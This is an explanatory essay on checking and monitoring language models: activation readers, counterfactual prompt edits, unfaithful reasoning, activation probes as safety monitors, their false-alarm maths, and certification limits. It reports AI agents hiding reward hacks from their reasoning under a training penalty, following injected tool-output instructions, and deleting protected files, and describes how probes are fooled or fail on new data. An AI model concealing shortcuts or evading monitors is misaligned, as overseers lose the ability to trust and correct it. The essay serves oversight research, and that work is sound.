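A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, one language model describes an activation vector h in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone:

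h → description → ĥ

Both start as copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make ĥ as close to h as possible, so a description scores better if it preserves more of what the vector encodes.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked their findings with other methods. Still, a description could contain a false detail without making the reconstruction much worse.

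Sparse autoencoders use the sum of features described earlier:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature at this token, and b is a constant vector. In a separate step, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "legal documents". An investigator then gets a list of labels for each token. Each label describes what the feature responds to across many texts, and may leave out what it contributes in the text being studied.

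### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

Nobody can check an explanation directly when the true cause of a behaviour is unknown. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore judged explanations by whether they help an observer predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. They built an automated system called CHIVE to find odd behaviours and run the experiments needed for such predictions.

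In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the upper limit as 9.

CHIVE finds such cases by having the target model answer each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% come from datasets with system prompts or tool use. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question for detecting it. It then writes edited versions of the prompt, collects 30 new responses to each and compares how often the behaviour occurs. When it renamed the parameters in Gemma's prompt from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. Removing the surrounding code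 made almost no difference. These changes in count measure how much weight the edited text carries, like the comparisons in the attribution experiments.

Opus also writes an explanation of each behaviour, in this case that the parameter names misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only against the measured changes, and don't treat these explanations as correct. The predictors are tested on claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The researchers count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because Opus had judged each of those edits worth testing.

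The researchers also removed claims about vague causes, edits whose effects they could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### No improvement on reading the transcript

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also query one of the three activation readers up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

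None of the readers helped. The table gives the AUC of three different predictors on the Gemma claims.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

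Gemini did considerably worse with two of the readers. For Opus, the researchers varied the number of queries and the number of tokens it could examine. Every difference from the transcript-only score was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each reader, without success.

The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of Gemma claims before filtering. The readers also added nothing on a harder set of claims about Qwen3-8B with reasoning, where the transcript left the predictor uncertain. The predictor's AUC on that set was 0.78, so it had room to improve.

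### The cue and the behaviour without the link

The readers' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, and it found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Searching every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

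Weaker clues were more common. The descriptions contained some support for the causal link in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of this support was already visible in the transcript. Adding it to a prediction based on the transcript alone raised the AUC by 0.001.

In the archive case, an activation reader might output "file under legal hold" at the note and "deleting an old archive" at the tool call. Both descriptions would be accurate, but an investigator could get them from the transcript, and neither shows whether the agent would have acted differently without the note.

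Some descriptions did help the predictor. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the descriptions referred to the distinction between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder wouldn't change the recommendation.

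Other descriptions from the autoencoder were misleading. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

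Overall, the readers made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. An auditor using such a reader might therefore be too quick to conclude that an agent had ignored the legal-hold note.

All three readers had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in Taboo. A legal hold is already in the prompt, so its appearance in a reader's output isn't unusual.

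Karvonen and colleagues leave open why the causal link is missing. The activations may contain it in a form that current readers don't detect, in which case better training could help. Or a single set of activations may not contain it, and investigators may need to examine the model's weights or circuits, as in the attribution graphs described earlier.

### From odd answers to safety investigations

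Anthropic uses the same kinds of reader in its system cards, so the result is directly relevant to those investigations. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why it may not fully apply to them. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer representations. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may contain more information than average.

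Another difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done under other conditions. Detecting a belief can be valuable in itself, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs often imply a causal claim. For example, a report that a model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. The timing of the reading also matters, because a model's representation of a deception it has already carried out could differ greatly from an intention to deceive.

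Most of these case studies also lack a comparison with somebody who saw only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues tried a version of this on four case studies from the paper on natural-language autoencoders. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The autoencoder may still have provided evidence for the right guess, but making the guess didn't require access to the activations.

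Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, wrote in a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum copy of the post, that the study was a fair test of activation readers and that the result lowered his opinion of them. But he doesn't think it tested the strongest case for them, because he expects them to be most useful where experiments on prompts are hardest. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is very difficult to build a convincing scenario in which a model could do such harm.

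The distinction is reasonable, but it means the readers are least tested where people would rely on them most. The study recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and, ideally, confirming them by changing the prompt or the activations. In the archive example, an investigator can easily do this by rerunning the agent with a different note.

### What written reasoning leaves out

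Written reasoning is faithful, as the term is used here, if it mentions the considerations that changed the model's decision. In the standard test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the original answer should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 and found that models often gave other reasons for answers that the hint had determined. By 2025, researchers were training models to acknowledge when a hint had affected their answer. Results on hints alone can overstate how well such training works. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that Hase and Potts tested in 2026 improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on a broader set of benchmark questions.

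More recent models still often fail to mention hints. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their answers, including some that a hint had changed. When a user's stated opinion had changed the answer to a moral question, Qwen3-8B credited the opinion in 1% of cases and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in none. When a hint had changed the answer to an exam question, they credited it in 9% and 38% of cases, respectively. The models gave these explanations after answering, with their usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the figures measure how well they explain themselves afterward, not what they write while deciding.

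CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and in its reasoning it attributed this choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

A model's reasoning can also leave out a decision without giving a false reason for it. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 reasoning traces, it didn't mention how it would portray him, and in the other three it treated his neutrality as a fact. Replacing Wilson's name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to three. An agent could ignore a legal hold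 in the same way, by writing a sensible clean-up plan that never mentions the note.

These are hand-picked examples from a small model with little room to reason, so they don't show how common the problem is. Written reasoning also contains useful information. The transcript-only predictor reached an AUC of 0.87 with it and 0.81 without it, although the two tests used different sets of claims.

### Reasoning under a penalty

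A developer who finds an agent writing "the archive is under legal hold, but I will delete it anyway" might penalise such sentences in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which something similar happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly completing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

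Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

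If the 26% increase applies to the same shortcuts as these percentages, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while the number it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. Someone reading the reasoning would still have learned about most of the shortcuts, but a developer who counted hacking-related terms would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

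In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Some models can also control their reasoning when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet. An innocent-looking transcript is less reassuring when the model can control its reasoning, although having that ability isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything.

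### Models trained to predict their own behaviour

Models that don't explain themselves well by default may be able to learn to. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments as training data to teach them. Each yes-or-no question followed one of the model's own responses and asked whether a described edit would substantially change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so its training data didn't depend on a more capable investigator.

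The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which were absent from the training data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when the hint had changed the model's answer, followed by the percentage when it hadn't. A perfect score would be 100 / 0. Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts for comparison.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
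|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 / 100 | 82 / 9 | 67 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99 / 99 | 83 / 53 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 32 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19 / 1 | 45 / 1 | 62 / 3 |

Qwen3-8B initially said yes in nearly every case, but learned to distinguish the cases fairly well when the hint was a user's opinion. Qwen3.5-397B also improved, but still denied the opinion's influence in 89% of the cases where it had changed the verdict. With an error rate that high, an agent's assurance that a warning didn't affect its decision would be very weak evidence.

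The training also worked on new CHIVE investigations, including ones based on simulated safety scenarios. Both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUC on every set and slightly exceeded it on the unfiltered claims.

There is no sign that the models had learned to look inward. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Both seem to have learned how the target model tends to behave, as an outside observer could. An earlier study did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, though only on hints, so the question isn't settled.

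Asking the model for a yes or no has limited practical use, because anyone who can describe the edit can usually run it. A model that could name a cause nobody had suspected would be more useful. When the researchers trained the models to do this, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Usefulness may also depend on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) reports that models' explanations helped people predict the models' outputs for news summaries, but left significant room for improvement for medical treatment suggestions.

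### Activation readers as monitors

Written reasoning may become a poorer source of evidence as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

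Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Monitoring requires less of activation readers than explanation does. If a description mentions concealment, or mentions a legal hold shortly before a deletion, a monitor can pass the case to a human without establishing what caused the action. The monitor can still miss cases, and an activation reader that is wrong too often will send the reviewer too many false alarms.

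Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

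## Whether a reading can certify that a decision is safe

A monitor that only passes doubtful cases to a human can still be useful even if it is wrong fairly often. It has to be more reliable if it replaces the human, because the lack of an alarm is then taken to certify that the deletion is safe.

Verification, as defined earlier, requires a known error rate under stated conditions. Here those conditions include new tasks, tools and model versions, and text designed to fool the monitor. The company also has to set the alarm threshold in advance, because the error rate depends on it. And the reading has to track whatever causes the action, or it could keep indicating safety while the agent's behaviour changes. This can't be assumed, because safety verdicts influenced actions only weakly, and activation readers did not help predict which edits to a prompt would matter.

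### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of which are unsafe, and a monitor flags 95% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. A reviewer would work through more than 50 false alarms for each real one and might well start to dismiss them. In general,

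share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of actions that are unsafe, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is small, f matters much more than t. Catching every unsafe action would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.0%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

The lack of an alarm is more informative. Of the 94,910 actions without one, five are unsafe, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. The risk is much lower, but those five actions still go through, and any of them could delete the only copy of something.

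### How many trials a low failure rate takes

The company might instead test the monitored agent until it has shown that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

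The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs on the same directory with different random seeds are closer to one trial than to a thousand. And the result covers only cases like those tested, so 30,000 clean-ups with warnings in directory listings would be weak evidence of how the model treats a warning in an email.

The monitor's miss rate is harder to establish because measuring it requires unsafe cases. To claim a miss rate below 1%, the company needs the monitor to catch every one of about 300 unsafe cases. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, ordinary use would produce that many in about 300,000 actions, and someone would have to check the actions that raised no alarm to find the misses. Researchers usually construct unsafe cases instead, but these may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

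### Detection at an affordable false-alarm rate

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on other datasets, several of which consisted of real text. The probes matched medium-sized language-model monitors in AUC while using about a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. In the example above, the probe's rates would mean 43 real alarms, 999 false ones and 57 misses. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false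 alarms directly affect users.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found an even wider gap between ranking and detection when testing probes on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. Just after the agent read a tool output containing an attacker's instruction, the probes predicted whether it would carry the instruction out. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Gao used a separate set of cases to choose thresholds that should, with 95% confidence, keep false alarms at or below 5% or 10% of cases.

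| Probe | False-alarm budget | Cases with a false alarm | Cases with a detected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 5% | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 |
| Average over the prompt | 10% | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Last token of the prompt | 5% | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 |
| Last token of the prompt | 10% | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |

The averaging probe had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts, yet it caught no attacks at the 5% budget. AUC covers every threshold, but a tight budget uses only the highest scores. If a few harmless cases score above nearly every attack, the threshold has to be set above them, and ranking the lower-scoring cases well doesn't help.

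The last-token probe had the opposite problem, raising false alarms in 18.7% of cases at the 10% budget. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, an excess this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. The new tasks therefore probably differed from those cases, and the threshold's guarantee didn't hold for them.

Agents also give a monitor many chances to be wrong. If it checks n steps of a safe task, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

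1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a ten-step task and 64% in a twenty-step task. Keeping that chance at 5% over twenty steps would require a rate of about 0.26% per step. Scores from neighbouring steps are usually correlated, which makes the true chance lower, but an operator can find it only by counting how many whole tasks contain a false alarm.

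Counting whole tasks shrinks the sample. Setting a threshold requires at least 59 independent safe tasks for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget, by the same formula as the rule of three. Gao had only 23 such tasks for an agent using a web browser, so the procedure produced no threshold, even though the probe's AUC was 0.874.

These experiments use one small model and 38 attack cases, just short of the 40 Gao had required in advance. Probes did better on other data. On the data from McKenzie and colleagues, adding a probe to a text classifier raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64% at the 5% budget. In an exploratory test on another dataset, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Some of the probes' weakness may therefore come from training them for the wrong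 goal.

A larger study produced much better results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to read the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam at every token. They used over a million labelled passages from agent runs and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless runs. The monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

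Because the limit applies to whole runs, false alarms don't multiply with each step. The harmless runs were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary use might produce fewer false alarms. Still, the rates are close to those in the invented example, and if only one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of the alarms would be real. The monitor also looks for cybercrime, and there is no cybercrime in a clean-up task where the agent overlooks a legal hold.

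### Harmful requests and unsafe behaviour

As with planted instructions, a monitor can detect a dangerous request without predicting how the model will respond. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model refused to write. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, but a company that used the request score to measure the model's behaviour would have counted the refusal as a failure.

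The mismatch is reversed in the archive case, where the request to delete an old archive is harmless. The danger is in how the agent responds to the note, so a request probe would not detect it.

Predicting behaviour from the prompt does seem possible. In the same study, probes on activations at the last prompt token predicted unsafe responses with an AUC of 0.983 on Llama and 0.889–0.938 on three other models. The Llama probe still reached 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where recognising that a request is harmful no longer helps. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about the coming response. But the responses were chat messages rather than tool calls, and language models judged which ones were unsafe. A high AUC also doesn't establish how many unsafe responses a monitor would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

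Li and colleagues also propose eleven checks for safety probes. Eight concern prediction, such as whether response length explains the result. Two concern causes, and one measures how far an attacker can shift the scores. An older set of probes passed five of the eight prediction checks, with incomplete results on the other three. The probes failed a check that requires three intervention methods to agree on which prompts are most affected by a change to the activations. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, produced rankings almost unrelated to those from the other two methods in all four model families. Anyone who wants to certify that a probe tracks the cause of an action therefore has to decide which method to trust.

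In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three small open-weight models as command-line agents on 194 tasks, about half of them malicious, and labelled each step by whether it directly carried out an attack. A linear probe, applied before every action, classified steps from new tasks with 95.4–99.2% accuracy, better than any of the language-model judges they tried.

They also tested whether the probe could flag an attack one step early by applying it to the step just before each attack. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 of 31 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These test sets contain no safe steps, so a probe that flagged every step would have scored 100%. With so few examples, 12 out of 13 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 64%. The training data from malicious tasks included only attacks and refusals, without the harmless steps in between, so the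 probe may have learned to recognise a malicious task that the agent hasn't refused rather than to predict the agent's next action. The researchers call the look-ahead results preliminary.

In another test, the user's task was harmless and the malicious instruction came from the environment. This is closer to the archive case, where the decisive text is in a tool output, and here the probe didn't reliably detect the attack. Steering the agent using the dimensions that the probe weighted most still reduced the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. Some of this reduction may be due to general disruption, because random directions also reduced attacks considerably in the researchers' other experiments. But a direction can evidently help control behaviour even when a probe fails to detect that control is needed.

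### New tasks, new versions and hostile text

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two other collections.

The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of the requests and keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless questions as malicious. Rewording the questions removed most of the errors. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

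A detection rate near zero doesn't prove that the information is missing. When Chen and colleagues moved a probe from judgment prompts to action prompts, a new threshold restored its accuracy. But choosing a new threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of case, and a company has none for a danger it didn't anticipate. When it does have examples, even a few can help. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 examples from the intended setting significantly improved their probes.

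The long histories of agents are another difficulty. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. When a probe averages over all tokens, a short harmful passage in a long text has little effect on the score. Basing the score on the highest-scoring tokens helped, but broad generalisation also required varied training data.

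Updating a model can also make a reading unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated models but left their probes unchanged. The probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusal were comparatively stable. Duan recommends retesting monitors by default after fine-tuning, so a certificate would have to specify the exact model version.

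Attackers are a harder problem than accidental change because they search for cases where the monitor fails. Li and colleagues made small changes to the activations that their older probes read, and the AUC fell almost to zero in all ten configurations they attacked, meaning the probes ranked nearly every pair of cases the wrong way round. This is a worst case, because the attack needs direct access to the activations, which someone who can only write a file doesn't have. Kramár and colleagues considered attackers who can only write prompts, and report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

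Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from replaying recorded attacks on Beam, where their monitor reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the recorded attacks weren't adapted to the monitor, so the replay doesn't show how well the monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

### What an alarm does to the task

An accurate prediction of failure can still lead to a worse outcome if the intervention it triggers disrupts the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict when agents would fail ordinary tasks. The model read the text of each run, not the activations, and had an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context.

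On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38% and left that of GLM-4.7 unchanged at about 70%. The net effect is

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks that the agent would fail on its own, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, it would give a loss of 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention.

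Steering a model after an alarm can also damage its output. On Luo and colleagues' malicious tasks, steering reduced the average attack success rate from 86% to 13%, but 18.5% of the outputs ended in repetition or broke off mid-sentence. Pausing to ask the user before a deletion is less disruptive, because the agent can resume where it left off.

### Duties left undone

A monitor that checks each action can approve every step of a run that ends badly, because the failure may be a step the agent never took. For example, an agent might copy an archive to a public folder so that a lawyer can inspect it, get permission to delete the original, and finish without removing the public copy.

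Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. Among programming runs by GLM-5.3 in which the code worked as requested, a language model labelled 56.9% as having an unfulfilled obligation and 30.0% as having a forbidden action. In one run by another model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but no server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old session stayed valid for too long.

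For a stricter test, the researchers collected 240 agent runs, half with unfulfilled obligations, and had two engineers correct the labels. They then asked 14 models to list what each agent had left undone. The best model found 49% of the unfulfilled obligations, and no model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had them. Models did worse when the obligation arose long before the end of the run. Five leading models found an average of 43% of obligations when at most four actions followed, but only 25% when more than sixteen did. Existing safety monitors did worst, finding at most 5.6%, perhaps because their training had focused on forbidden actions.

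Feng and colleagues trained a small model for this purpose, and it found 57.5%. When another agent received the model's list before finishing, it completed 15.1% of tasks both correctly and securely, up from 6.5%. This is an improvement, but most tasks still ended without a working and secure solution. All these monitors read text. An activation probe for omissions would also have to be applied at a particular point, and the obvious one is the end of the run, because until then the agent may still intend to clean up.

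### Screening, escalation and checks outside the model

Probes can still be useful, because under the rule for asking the user, qL > c, even a weak alarm can be worth acting on. In the invented example, q after an alarm is 1.9%, so a question is justified whenever the possible loss is more than about 54 times the burden of the interruption. Losing the only copy of a court record easily meets that condition, but losing temporary files doesn't, which is a good reason to use different thresholds for different actions.

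Probes also take little enough compute to run on every step. Gao points out that a fixed network computes the activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. A good enough reader of the text could in principle match any probe, but having a second large model read every step takes time and money.

Operators can therefore use a probe to decide which cases deserve a slower check. Suppose that a probe with a deliberately low threshold catches 99 of the 100 unsafe actions and flags 20% of the safe ones. A language model then examines these 20,079 cases, confirms 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. A human receives about 294 cases instead of 5,090, and about a third of them are real. (These rates are invented too.)

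In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and called a language model for the 8% of cases in between. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Google now uses such probes in production. But escalation mainly saves effort. In the invented example, about six unsafe actions still get through, because the probe misses one that the language model never examines, and the language model misses about five more.

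When a deletion is flagged, the system could also rerun the agent with an edited prompt, as in the attribution experiments. If the agent deletes the archive whether the note is removed, made neutral or made clearer, the note isn't controlling its decision, regardless of what a probe reads from the activations. This test takes several extra runs, and a person or program must first identify the text to edit, so it can't reveal the influence of an overlooked warning.

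An output check works on the action itself, so it doesn't depend on what the model has understood. An ordinary program between the agent and the file system could look up every path in a register of legal holds, or move deleted files to a folder where they stay recoverable for 30 days. The lookup would miss a hold that appears only in a note, but a file deleted that way could still be restored from the recovery folder.

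Fewer unsafe actions get through when either of two checks can stop an action. If one check misses 5% of unsafe actions, the other misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.5%. Errors are rarely independent when both checks depend on the same text, since an oddly worded hold might get past both a probe and a language model. A register is more likely to catch what they miss because it doesn't depend on how the note is worded.

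### What a combination can certify

With enough testing, a company could certify a failure rate for the whole system. It might certify with 95% confidence that a named version of the agent, with specified tools, thresholds and checks, permanently deletes a protected file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks like those tested. This would require about 30,000 trials without a failure, run on the complete system, including the human reviewers, who may become less careful after hundreds of false alarms. Probes could help the system reach such a low rate, but the evidence for the rate would come from counting failures in the trials.

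An output check can support a stronger claim. If the checking program is correct and the agent can reach the files only through it, the agent cannot remove any file in the register, whatever it decides. Engineers can test the program, or even prove it correct, without interpreting the language model.

Neither certificate establishes that a particular decision is safe. A failure rate describes a large group of decisions, and the deletion in front of the user may be one of the rare failures or a kind the tests left out. The certificate also doesn't cover duties that nobody thought to test for, and it stops being valid when the company fine-tunes the model or adds a tool. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks either, because an attacker who finds one note that fools every check can reuse it repeatedly, and 30,000 successful trials on ordinary notes don't limit how often an attacker will do so.
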